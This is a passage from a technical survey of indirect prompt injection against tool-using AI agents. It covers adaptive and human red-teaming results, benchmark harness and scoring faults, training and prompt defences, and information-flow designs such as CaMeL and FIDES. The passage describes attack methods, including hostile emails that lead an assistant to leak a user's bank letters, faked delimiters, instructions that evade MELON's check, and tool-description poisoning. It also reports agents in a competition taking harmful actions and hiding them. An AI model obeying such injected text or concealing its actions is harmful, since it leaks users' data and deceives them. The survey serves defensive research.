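With GPT-5 Mini, the static attack never succeeded, even with no defence. A builder who used this attack to test PromptGuard on that model would have measured a 0% success rate and might have credited PromptGuard, although the search attack succeeded equally often with and without it. Spotlighting and PIGuard reduced the search attack's success against GPT-5 Mini. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger attack budget would overcome these defences too, but they did not test this.

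The defence MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarize the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, MELON treats the call as the result of an injection. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B without any information about the defence. When the attacking model was given information about how MELON worked, it wrote instructions that applied only when the task was not a summary, and the success rate rose to 95%.

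People did better than the search attack. In 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one person succeeded in every one, while the search attack succeeded in 69%. Among the people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75%.

These attackers could try hundreds of texts and watch what the agent did, and the search attack also received the detectors' confidence scores. A stranger writing to someone's mailbox usually lacks these advantages. But a stranger with access to the same model and defence could practise on a private copy and send only the text that worked. This can take few attempts, since the search attack typically needed 13 queries to first succeed against Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defence.

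Nasr and colleagues did not test the tool filter, CaMeL or similar designs that fix the agent's plan before it reads outside data. In most of the scenarios they selected, the attack could not have changed such a plan, so it would have failed automatically. Their results are strong evidence against relying on a model or a filter to recognize hostile text, but they don't show that restricting the agent's actions fails.

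### Attacks that never reach the model

A faulty harness can produce a wrong result even when the attack is strong. Shaw audited an earlier benchmark whose harness inserted the attack only if a description of the data source matched one of four fixed phrases. The description did not match for 39 of the 43 attacks, so the harness ran those scenarios without the intended attack, gave no error and counted each one as an attack trial.

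A mistake in the test setup can easily produce a false attack success rate of zero, since a model can't follow an instruction it never receives. For example, a tester might put the hostile email in an archive folder when `search_emails` covers only the inbox. The tool works correctly, but the assistant never reads the email, so the test records no successful attacks.

In the benchmark that Shaw audited, by contrast, the errors mostly overstated how often attacks succeeded. The shared environment already contained one crude attack, which the harness reused dozens of times, and the scoring counted any use of the attacker's target tool as a success. The reported attack success rate against Llama 3.1 8B was 62.8%, but in Shaw's corrected harness it was 0 out of 43. The model read the hostile content in 41 of those cases, so failed delivery does not explain the zero. However, Shaw used only static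 attacks and does not claim that the model is safe.

Models that can't use tools also produce false zeros. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B made no valid tool calls in ten trivial tasks, so it could not have carried out an attack either. Shaw reports its security as unmeasurable. The earlier benchmark had given Gemma 4 12B a reputation for the same weakness, but it completed all ten tasks once the environment contained the files they required.

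To prevent such errors, the corrected harness runs only if the attack's location exists, the user's task requires reading it, the attacker's goal uses tools and data that exist, and the agent can complete the user's task. It also saves every tool call so that others can rescore the results. These checks make a test valid, but they don't ensure a strong attack or a large sample. Against GPT-5.6-terra, 1 of 43 attacks succeeded without a defence and none succeeded with a defence that limited its tools, a difference that could easily be chance. Shaw calculates that detecting even a drop from 60% to 35% would take 62 attack scenarios per condition. Shaw audited only one benchmark, so it is unclear how common these faults are in others.

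An attack can also sit too late in the task for the agent to reach it. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, placed the same kind of attack in the result of the first, second, third, fourth or fifth tool call. There were 20 scenarios, each of which needed only three calls:

| Tool call containing the attack | Successes in 20 runs | Runs that reached the attack | Success rate in those runs |
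|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 18 | 67% |
| Second | 4 | 7 | 57% |
| Third | 2 | 7 | 29% |
| Fourth | 0 | 4 | 0% |
| Fifth | 0 | 1 | 0% |

GPT-4o-mini's overall attack success rate fell from 60% to 20% between the first and second positions. But among runs that reached the attack, it fell only from 67% to 57%, so most of the drop came from attacks the model never read. The later rows have too few runs to support a conclusion. Rashidi suggests cleaning only the first tool result, since it accounted for two-thirds of the successes. That might protect very short tasks, but an agent doing one of AgentDyn's seven-step tasks would read many more results.

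### Scoring errors and missing utility

Rashidi counts an attack as successful if a particular string, such as the attacker's address, appears in the arguments of a tool that takes an action. This is better than counting every use of the tool, but it can still produce false positives and false negatives. If the mail assistant quotes the address when warning the user's IT department about a suspicious message, the test records a successful attack. It also misses a successful attack if the assistant leaks the bank letters through a shortened link that the tester didn't anticipate.

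Checking the environment's state solves some of these problems, because the tester can see who received the letters. It can still miss an attack that changes only what the assistant tells the user, such as a hidden instruction in a hotel listing that makes the assistant recommend that hotel. To catch this kind of attack, the tester needs a separate check on the assistant's answer.

Automated attackers can exploit weak scoring too. In the tests of StruQ, the attacking model raised its score by repeating a string many times, which made the target more likely to repeat it but showed nothing useful about StruQ. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the successful attacks by hand. In their human competition, the automatic scoring sometimes failed, and human judges decided appeals.

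A test that leaves out utility can make a defence look better than it is. PIGuard stopped every static attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro but lowered utility from 74% to 39%, partly because detectors flag harmless text. Protect AI also wrongly flagged and deleted some of the secrets that attackers were trying to steal, which made those attacks impossible. Nasr and colleagues excluded these attack goals from Protect AI's results because the deletions would have looked like successful defence.

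### What zero successes can prove

Suppose a tester attacks the mail assistant 100 times and never succeeds. The true success rate might still be above zero. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295, or about 3%.

For larger samples, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. Shaw and Rashidi use the Wilson interval, a two-sided method that gives somewhat higher bounds. With it, 0 successes in 43 trials give an upper bound of 8.2%, and 0 in 20 give 16.1%.

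A small rate matters when an attacker can try repeatedly. If each independent attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is:

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.394, or about 39%.

The tester's 100 failed attacks don't rule out this risk. If attacks on an assistant succeeded 0.5% of the time, all 100 would still fail in about 61% of tests. If the true rate were at the upper bound of 3%, an attacker with 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The tester would need about 600 independent trials without a successful attack to lower the upper bound to 0.5%.

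Both calculations assume that the trials are independent, which is often untrue. Sending the same text repeatedly to a model with its randomness turned off gives nearly the same result every time, so 100 repetitions provide little more information than one. Reusing scenarios has a similar effect. *NetInjectBench* reports an upper bound of 1.58% for the policy gate's 240 runs, but those runs are the same 80 scenarios on three models. If the three models always gave the same result, there would effectively be 80 trials and the bound would be 4.6%.

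Attempts also differ in difficulty. Suppose the 0.5% average comes from an attack that always works in 1 scenario out of 200 and never works in the others. An attacker who picks one scenario at random and attacks it 100 times then has a 0.5% chance of success, much less than 39%. But an adaptive attacker learns from each failure, so later attempts are more likely to succeed and the risk can be much higher than 39%.

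The upper bound also applies only to the kind of attack tested. If the static results for GPT-5 Mini come from the same 80 cases as the search attack, zero successes would give an upper bound of 3.7%, but the search attack succeeded in 75% of cases against the same undefended model.

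## Experiments that change the instructions or the model

A builder can try to make an agent safer by changing the prompt or using a specially trained model, without changing the agent's tools or permissions. If the model still follows a hostile instruction, nothing else stops the resulting tool call, so safety depends on how rarely that happens. Much of the research dates from 2024 and used models that are now obsolete, but later work still tests and extends its methods.

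### Warnings and reminders in the prompt

The simplest change is to add a sentence to the system prompt (the builder's standing instructions) telling the model not to obey anything in the documents it reads. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested such a warning on 1,000 documents, each with a planted instruction to drop the task and reply with a single keyword. When the task was to summarize the document, the warning made almost no difference to GPT-3.5-Turbo. An older model, text-davinci-003, improved more, but its attack success rate remained high.

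Prompts that included examples of attacks and good responses worked much better, lowering the attack success rate on GPT-3.5-Turbo to below 5%. Hines and colleagues are wary of this result because the examples resembled the attacks in the test. A builder can also include only examples of known attacks.

Another option is Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after each tool result. It did little to stop the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues, which often presented the attacker's task as a necessary step in the user's task.

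### Spotlighting

Spotlighting changes the returned text itself so that the model can recognize it as data, and the system prompt explains the change. Hines and colleagues tested three versions on the same kind of keyword attack:

| Method | What happens to the text | Attack success rate, GPT-3.5-Turbo, summaries | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delimiting | A symbol goes before and after it | About half the undefended rate of 60% | The attacker can write the closing symbol into the text |
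| Marking | A symbol replaces every space | 3.1%, down from about 50% | The attacker can write without spaces |
| Encoding | The harness converts it to base64, a standard code of letters, digits and a few symbols | 0.0% | Weaker models misread the encoded text |

Builders can make marking harder to evade by choosing a new random marker for each request and inserting it at random places. If the marker is five characters drawn from a set of 20, for example, an attacker has a 1 in 3.2 million chance of guessing it. Marking didn't reduce GPT-3.5-Turbo's performance on four language benchmarks, but encoding reduced it badly. GPT-4 handled encoded text well on most tasks.

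Chrome for Developers recommends delimiting text when the risk is low and encoding it in base64 when the risk is high. Base64 makes the text about 33% longer, but it prevents an attacker from faking a delimiter.

Hines and colleagues admitted that they didn't clearly understand why spotlighting helps. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google's researchers reported a likely reason. They inserted a marker after every eight characters in an email's sender, subject and body. The markers worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger the model, so the researchers expected them to work poorly against attacks in some languages. If they are right, the model learns little from the markers about where the text came from, and an attacker only needs wording that still works with the markers inserted. That would fit the adaptive tests, in which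 spotlighting failed more than 95% of the time.

The 2024 paper compares the problem to early telephone networks, which sent control signals over the same line as callers' voices. Moving the signals to another frequency prevented accidental interference, but callers could still imitate the tones to make free calls. Phone companies solved this by moving the control signals to a separate channel. Spotlighting resembles the change of frequency, and current language models have no separate channel for instructions.

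### Training a model to rank its sources

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank system messages above user messages, and user messages above tool outputs. The model still had to follow lower-ranked instructions that were compatible with higher-ranked ones. For example, a car dealer's assistant should agree to answer in Spanish but not to sell a car for a dollar.

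To create training data for compatible instructions, the researchers had a language model write a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split it into "write a poem", "use Spanish" and "use 20 lines". They placed these pieces at different levels of the hierarchy and trained their model to give the same answer as for the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one.

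Wallace and colleagues produced injections in web search results by training a second model with a reward for confusing the first. The correct answer was the one that the original results would have produced. They treated every instruction in tool output as one to ignore. This rule is simple, but it would cause an agent to fail tasks like those in *AgentDyn*, which depend on helpful instructions in returned data.

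Training improved robustness by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training data, including injections through tools other than the browser. It also worked far better than stating the ranking in a system prompt. However, the trained model refused more harmless requests that looked like attacks, and its developers expected powerful attacks to keep working. OpenAI later used the method in GPT-4o mini.

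*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the idea by using five levels and penalizing severe violations more heavily during training.

*When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues that even ordinary training conversations teach models to rank messages by label, because they mostly show models obeying system and user messages. Correct labels are therefore a security requirement, since text with a privileged label has more influence over the model. Suppose the mail assistant's harness pastes the results of `search_emails`, including a hostile email, into the user's message. The tool is correct and the model may be well trained, but that training now makes the model more likely to obey the email because it has the user's label. A model's trained resistance therefore depends partly on agent design.

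### StruQ and SecAlign

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) combines training with ordinary code that builds the model's input. The code separates the instruction from the data with reserved tokens and deletes any copies of those tokens from the data, so an attacker can't fake the boundary.

They then trained the model on a standard set of instructions, data and correct answers. They left half of the examples unchanged. In a quarter, they added an unrelated instruction to the end of the data. In the remaining quarter, they put a fake answer before the unrelated instruction, as if the model had already finished the original task. The correct answer was always the answer to the original instruction. (Examples that had no data stayed unchanged.)

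With the defence, hand-written attacks on Llama-7B and Mistral-7B succeeded at most 2% of the time, compared with up to 96% without it. But GCG, a gradient attack, still succeeded 58% of the time against Llama, down from 97%. These tests involved no tools, and the attacker only tried to make the model print a certain word.

StruQ's training raises the probability of the correct answer but doesn't directly lower the probability of obeying the attacker. *SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) added this second goal. Each training example has an input with an injection, a good answer and a bad answer. The instruction might be "What does the plumber charge?" and the data an invoice that ends with "Write a poem about rain." The good answer gives the price, and the bad answer is the poem. Nobody had to write the attacks, because the injected instruction and its answer came from another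 example in the same dataset.

Training then minimizes this loss:

loss = −log σ(β × (change for good answer − change for bad answer))

Each change is the answer's current log-probability minus its log-probability before this training began. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, here 0.1. At the start both changes are zero, so the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If the good answer's log-probability rises by 5 and the bad answer's falls by 15, the loss is −log σ(2), or about 0.13. Comparing the model with its earlier version discourages large changes that could make it incoherent.

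The strongest of the gradient and other optimized attacks had these success rates:

| Model | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 89% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 97% | 45% | 8% |

Attacks designed for these defences did better. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) exploited a weakness in the filter, which removes only exact copies of the reserved tokens. Its attack built a fake boundary from the tokens most similar to them inside the model. On one benchmark, this raised GCG's success against both defences by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) reports that SecAlign resists almost all ordinary GCG attacks, but that attacks tailored to the model's architecture break it.

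SecAlign also turned out to be costly for agents. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, found that it had taught models a shortcut. The injected instruction always came at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whichever instruction came last. At the start of an agent's task, the last instruction is the user's request, and the model often responded with nothing at all. Moving about half of the injections to the beginning of the data fixed this. The following results are for Llama 3.3 70B on AgentDojo, and both trained versions learned from answers that the original model had written:

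| Training | Utility without attacks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 14.7% |
| Injections always at the end | 15.5% | 0% |
| Injections at the beginning or end | 84.5% | 1.9% |

The version with no successful attacks was nearly useless as an agent. The improved version is much more practical, but the 1.9% attack success rate was measured with static attacks. The search attack described earlier succeeded against Meta-SecAlign 96% of the time.

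### Changing the model's internal activations

*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) edits a model's activations while it reads, instead of changing its weights. It compares activations from cases in which the model follows an injected instruction with activations from cases in which it doesn't. The average difference gives a direction in activation space that roughly corresponds to treating text as an instruction. The defence subtracts this direction from the activations at every token of tool output, so it doesn't have to detect which emails are hostile.

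Across five open-weight models, CounterSteer reduced the success rate of attacks in AgentDojo from between 10% and 49% to between 0.6% and 7.9%. When not under attack, the models kept 93% to 100% of their utility, although utility fell further on some tasks that required reasoning about the returned text. An adaptive attacker's success rate fell from 67% to 17.5% on one model and from 73% to 18.8% on another. The results are promising, but Russinovich tested his own defence, and other researchers may find better attacks.

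CounterSteer is weaker when the attacker changes the details of a call that the user wanted. For example, a hostile email might get the assistant to include the attacker's payment link in the message to Anna. Russinovich recommends controls that track where each argument came from, which is a matter of agent design. CounterSteer also needs access to the model's internals, so a builder who rents a closed model can't add it.

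### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a public competition described by Dziemian and colleagues, ran for three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Of its 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents using tools, 15 coding and 8 operating a graphical interface. The published attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and exclude four scenarios from a trial round.

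The rules gave attackers more information than a stranger would normally have. They knew exactly which harmful action to aim for and could see the earlier conversation and which tools the agent had used. They controlled one piece of outside text, such as part of an email, and could not send a follow-up after the agent responded. The organizers also asked developers to switch off any filters around their models. Dziemian and colleagues call the results an upper bound on vulnerability to such single-turn attacks. That is reasonable as far as the attackers' knowledge goes, but attackers with more time or skill could still do better.

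In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and concealed it in its final reply. Ordinary code checked the action, and a language model judged the concealment. The concealment requirement accounts for part of the gap between the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those were also judged concealed. For Opus 4.5 the share judged concealed was 23.7%, which implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. The gap in harmful actions alone, which matters more to a user whose bank letters have leaked, is therefore closer to eightfold than seventeenfold.

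Participants could also experiment before submitting an attack for judging. They submitted only 67,634 of their attempts, and about 13% of those succeeded. The published rates count the unsubmitted attempts as failures.

Attackers made about 19,600 attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12,000 against Opus 4.5. However, most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and models with more attackers did not have clearly higher success rates. The organizers also reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model that could process them. These succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% of the time against Opus 4.5, so the large gap remained when both models faced the same attacks. This comparison favours the more resistant models, because most of the attacks came from successes against weaker ones.

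### The model as a separate factor

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.5 were tested on the same 37 counted scenarios, with the same tools and no extra safeguards, so the seventeenfold spread shows that replacing the model can greatly change an agent's risk even when the builder changes nothing else. Some of the difference could come from settings, since step-by-step reasoning was on for Gemini 2.5 Pro and off for Opus 4.5.

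General ability poorly predicts resistance to attacks. The correlation between attack success and scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, was weak and could easily be chance (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on that test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2. The comparison is imperfect because Kimi K2 can't process images and so skipped the graphical scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that the model's family and training matter more than general ability. Special training against attacks didn't guarantee strong resistance either, since Meta's SecAlign model was among the open-weight models, which were generally less resistant than the Claude and GPT models.

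The size of the gap also depends on how it is measured. Opus 4.5 was about 17 times as resistant as Gemini 2.5 Pro per attempt. But a persistent group of attackers still succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 counted scenarios, compared with all 37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Gray Swan, a security company, ran the Arena and wrote the report. Anthropic, whose models did best, had proposed the competition and commented on its design, and several other developers were involved. Hiding the models' names from participants made favouritism less likely. Developers also test their own models. Anthropic, for example, has used Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan. Results from such tests are comparable only if the tests use similar attacks and the same safeguards, because a filter can lower the attacks' success rate without making the model more resistant.

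### Whether better models will be enough

One argument for relying on better models is that they have quickly become more resistant to attacks. In the Arena's rerun, the attacks that succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded only 16% of the time against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. If this continued, attacks might become too rare or too difficult to matter for many uses. Better training also helps without making the user confirm more actions or removing useful tools.

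Chrome for Developers, by contrast, argues that no one can guarantee safety inside a model because models are probabilistic. Randomness alone doesn't justify this conclusion, since engineers can plan for random disk failures by measuring how often disks fail. But an attacker chooses the text that the model reads and can keep searching for text that works. A success rate measured with one group of attackers therefore doesn't limit how often the next group will succeed. The 44 attacks in the rerun that had beaten Opus 4.5 also succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against every other model, so an attack developed against one model can also threaten agents that use others.

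A low success rate also doesn't limit the damage from each successful attack. If a mail service received 10,000 hostile emails and 0.5% of them worked, there would be 50 successful attacks, each of which could leak everything the assistant can read. A model ten times as resistant would reduce the number to five, but each leak could be just as large. To make each leak smaller, the builder has to restrict what the assistant can read or where it can send data.

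Whether a better model is enough therefore depends on what the agent can do. It may be enough for an assistant that summarizes public web pages, where a mistake is usually easy to correct. It is a poor reason to let an agent read private mail and write to any address without confirmation, and Dziemian and colleagues call for defences in the surrounding system. But restricting an agent's actions can't fully replace the model's resistance to hostile instructions. If an email causes the assistant to leave a contract deadline out of a summary, the assistant may not have made a forbidden tool call, so the model's resistance may be the only protection.

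## Proofs about agents that keep returned data from choosing actions

A builder can also assume that the model will obey any hostile email it reads, and design the agent so that obeying achieves little. Several designs do this by keeping returned text away from the model that chooses the tool calls. Ordinary code enforces the separation, so researchers can prove properties of the agent's calls that hold whatever an email contains. But the proofs assume that the tools behave as described and that their data has correct labels, so these designs depend less on the model and more on tool correctness.

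### The dual-model pattern

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the work between two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but it never reads an email. The quarantined model reads emails but has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary code, passes material between them. The request about the plumber's invoice would take three steps:

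1. The privileged model calls `search_emails`. The controller stores the results as `$VAR1` and gives the model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks for the amount owed in `$VAR1`. The controller gives the emails to the quarantined model and stores its answer as `$VAR2`.
3. The privileged model calls `send_email` with Anna's address and `$VAR2`. The controller fills in the amount and sends the message.

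If the results include a hostile email asking for the bank letters, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't send anything. The controller passes the quarantined model's answer to the privileged model only if it can check the answer against a fixed list, such as "invoice" or "other".

Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build, and a single mistake that lets quarantined text reach the privileged model removes the protection. A hostile email could also make the quarantined model write a summary that persuades the user to paste private data into a website.

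*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes another weakness, which researchers at Google DeepMind found. In their example, the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. Hostile text in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model receives only a variable name, so it sends the document to the attacker.

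### Plan-then-execute and CaMeL

In a plan-then-execute agent, a planner writes every step before the agent reads any outside text, and the harness runs only those steps. A hostile email can't add a step, but it can still change a value that a planned step uses, such as a recipient's address.

CaMeL, Google DeepMind's design, adds a check on those values. A privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. If the user's request includes Anna's address, the program might be:

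```
emails = search_emails("plumber invoice")
amount = ask_quarantined_model("How much do we owe?", emails)
send_email(to="anna@example.com", body=amount)
```

A custom interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from. `emails` contains outside text, so it is untrusted. `amount` is also untrusted, because the quarantined model produced it from `emails`. Anna's address is trusted because it came from the user. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a rule for that tool. The rule for `send_email` could allow the message if the recipient is trusted and otherwise ask the user.

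The quarantined model's task is easier, so a small model on the user's own computer can do it. The company that runs the planner then never receives the user's mail. But CaMeL's developers acknowledge that someone has to write and maintain the rules, and that users who face too many confirmations may start approving everything.

Dongol (2026) notes in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* that CaMeL's security was argued from its design but not proved. CaMeL's use of Python makes a proof harder. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), features such as exceptions and dynamic typing prevent strong guarantees about where information flows, and a small, purpose-built language would be safer.

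### Non-interference

The property that a proof would ideally establish is non-interference. Let *t* be everything trusted, including the user's request and the security rules, and let *u* be the text that outsiders wrote. Let C(*t*, *u*) be the agent's controlled calls, in order. For the mail assistant, this list records the tools and the recipients. The agent satisfies non-interference if

C(*t*, *u*) = C(*t*, *u*′) for every *t*, *u* and *u*′.

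Two runs that differ only in untrusted content make the same controlled calls. If the models answer randomly, the runs are compared using the same random choices in both.

When the invoice program runs to the end, C is a search followed by an email to Anna, whatever the emails contain. C omits the amount because the amount has to depend on the plumber's email.

Suppose the user asks the assistant to reply to the address printed on the invoice. If the harness refuses every recipient that came from an email, two runs still make the same calls, but the harness also refuses the plumber's genuine address. Accepting any address in the user's contacts would be more convenient, but the sender of a hostile email could then choose which contact gets the message. Non-interference would therefore fail even though no stranger received anything.

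Exceptions can break the property too. If a hostile email makes the quarantined model return an invalid amount, the program may stop before it emails Anna.

Another gap appears when a program chooses between two branches. Suppose the assistant asks the quarantined model whether the plumber has finished, then emails Anna "yes" or "no". Both words and the recipient come from the trusted program, so they pass a check on their labels, even though the plumber's email determined which word Anna received. Dongol proves that a similar program can leak private notes one bit at a time. CaMeL's strict mode, which also labels values according to the conditions that led to them, should close this gap, but Dongol's proofs don't cover that mode.

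### FIDES and its labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that lets the planner choose its steps as it goes. FIDES gives every piece of data a trust label, which marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a secrecy label, which lists who may read it. Anything made from several pieces is untrusted if any piece is, and only people who may read every piece may read the result. For example, if the user and the bank may read the bank letter, and the user and the plumber may read the invoice, only the user may read a summary of both.

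When a tool returns data whose labels are stricter than those of the planner's context, the harness stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), CaMeL and FIDES both use the dual-model pattern to keep untrusted data out of the planner's context. In FIDES, however, the planner sees trusted parts of a result, which might include an email's date. The planner can also open a variable, but then its whole context takes on the variable's labels.

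Before each tool call, the harness checks the labels against a policy. One rule requires the decision to make the call, and arguments such as the recipient, to be trusted. The mail assistant's calls would have these results:

| Requested call | Decision to call | Recipient | Text sent | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `search_emails` for the invoice | Trusted | None | None | Runs it |
| `send_email` to Anna with the amount | Trusted | Trusted | Untrusted | Runs it |
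| `send_email` to an address from an email body | Trusted | Untrusted | Untrusted | Refuses it |
| `send_email` to an outside address with the bank letters, after the planner opened the hostile email | Untrusted | Untrusted | Untrusted | Refuses it |

The harness blocks the third call because the recipient came from text that an outsider could have written, and the last call because the planner had already read such text. It doesn't need to determine whether the email is hostile in either case. However, once the planner has opened the email, the harness also blocks a harmless message to Anna.

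A second rule allows data to go only to its permitted readers. Anna is not a permitted reader of the plumber's invoice, so this rule would block the message the user asked for. A builder can exempt such messages, on the grounds that a trusted decision to share something is probably intentional.

Costa and colleagues prove explicit secrecy, a weaker property than non-interference. For secrets, non-interference means that two runs that differ only in private data look the same to an attacker. Explicit secrecy covers data that flows directly into a call but not what an attacker can infer from which calls the agent makes. They considered full non-interference too restrictive because it would in effect ban any visible call after the agent had read something private.

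They tested FIDES in AgentDojo with GPT-4o:

| Agent | Successful attacks | Utility, workspace | Utility, travel | Utility, banking | Utility, Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES without label checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

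The label checks stopped the attacks in both kinds of agent, and hiding data in variables recovered some of the lost utility. Average utility across the four environments still fell from 84% for the ordinary agent to 50% for FIDES with checks. Some of this loss came from GPT-4o confusing variables, and the newer o1 model raised FIDES's utility in the travel environment to 68%. Other failures were intentional, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids.

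The zeros are weak evidence of how accurate labels would be in practice. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so no attack could arrive through a field with the wrong label. They also excluded attacks that altered text without changing the agent's calls or leaking private data.

### What the proofs assume about tools

The trusted base of a security claim is the set of components that must work correctly for the claim to hold. FIDES keeps the quarantined model out of it, because the harness treats that model's answers as untrusted. The trusted base still includes the harness, the policy, the labels and the tools:

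| Assumption | How it could fail in the mail assistant |
|---|---|
| The tool is honest | `send_email` delivers the message to Anna and secretly copies it to the tool's author |
| Labels are accurate | `search_emails` marks a stranger's message as trusted, so the planner reads it and its later calls also count as trusted |
| Results match their declared types | A field that should hold only "yes" or "no" holds a paragraph of instructions, and the harness shows it to the planner |
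| The tool has no hidden effects | `search_emails` also posts each query to a public log |

The builder can enforce some of this in harness code, for example by rejecting a result of the wrong type. Costa and colleagues wrote code around each tool to add the labels, so they didn't rely on the tools' developers to add them. Their code still needed correct information. It treated an email's sender and recipients as its readers, although someone could have shared the email more widely.

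They also suggest that a system could relabel a document as trusted after a classifier finds no attack in it. That would put the classifier in the trusted base, and any attack it missed would also get past the label checks. Costa and colleagues warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantee.

Dongol's theorems assume that every tool call and every read of outside text goes through the harness. An agent that also runs an unmonitored browser breaks this assumption. The theorems also assume that an attacker cannot write to any source the agent treats as trusted, so a calendar that accepts invitations from strangers cannot be treated as trusted. Displaying a reply can also break the guarantee if the reply loads an image from the attacker's website.

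### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

Non-interference for secrets would rule out many useful agents. Suppose a user wants the assistant to send their calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. What a stranger receives then depends on private data, as the user intended.

Dongol compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and harness checks, but whose model never follows instructions in outside text. The agent is relatively secure if an attacker can't use it to tell apart any two values of the private data that the reference agent would keep indistinguishable. If a hostile email makes the agent send the calendar, it still passes, because a genuine meeting request would have made the reference agent send it too. The agent fails if the email also makes it send a password reset code.

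The main result, the fence theorem, concerns a harness that responds to the agent's first read of untrusted text by withdrawing every tool an attack could call. If the harness never restores those tools, the agent is relatively secure for any plan. The theorem covers attacks in which each injected instruction triggers one call, and it assumes that private data doesn't affect whether the model obeys the instruction.

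Isabelle, a program that checks formal proofs, verified the theorem and the study's results for 25 small example agents. Errors in the logic are therefore unlikely, and the main doubt is whether a real agent meets the assumptions. The examples are still useful as warnings:

- If the harness withdraws `send_email` only after the agent has read the hostile email, the attack can use the tool first.
- If the user approves the use of `send_email` without approving the exact message, an attack can use up the approval to send something else.
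- If the quarantined model writes a reply from both private notes and a stranger's email, CaMeL-style labels stop the notes from leaking, but the harness also refuses every honest reply.
- An agent can be secure with only an inbox tool and secure with only a tool for fetching web pages, but leak private data when it has both.

An agent can pass the comparison without being useful. An agent that can't call any tools passes, because the reference agent can't call them either. The comparison can also be too lenient. Suppose anyone can use a service to check whether a guess at a secret code is right. An attack that reveals the whole code still passes, because for any two codes, some guess would be right for one and wrong for the other. Dongol defines a stricter version that rejects this attack.

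### When the tool itself is hostile

FIDES treats tool descriptions as trusted, so tool poisoning can get past its main rule. A malicious server could include an instruction in a tool description to send a copy of every message to an outside address. The planner would treat the instruction as trusted, so its call to `send_email` would count as a trusted decision. The rule about permitted readers could still stop the bank letters from being sent there, if the builder had kept it.

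Dongol lists tool poisoning as out of scope but works through two examples in an appendix. In the first, a malicious tool's description includes an instruction to call that tool with the user's SSH key, which can give access to other computers, in a hidden argument. In the second, called shadowing, the description includes an instruction to send the user's email to the attacker through an honest mail server. Both attacks leak data if the harness doesn't restrict the tools.

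The fence theorem can cover these attacks if the agent treats the descriptions as untrusted text. The harness must then withdraw almost every tool at the start of the session, leaving only the one that sends mail to the user's chosen recipient. Withdrawing just the malicious server's tools does not stop shadowing, because the leak goes through the honest server. The example also assumes that trusted code carries out the user's plan. In the attack researchers originally reported, the model read the descriptions and then planned the calls itself, as the mail assistant's model does, so the theorem would not protect that model.

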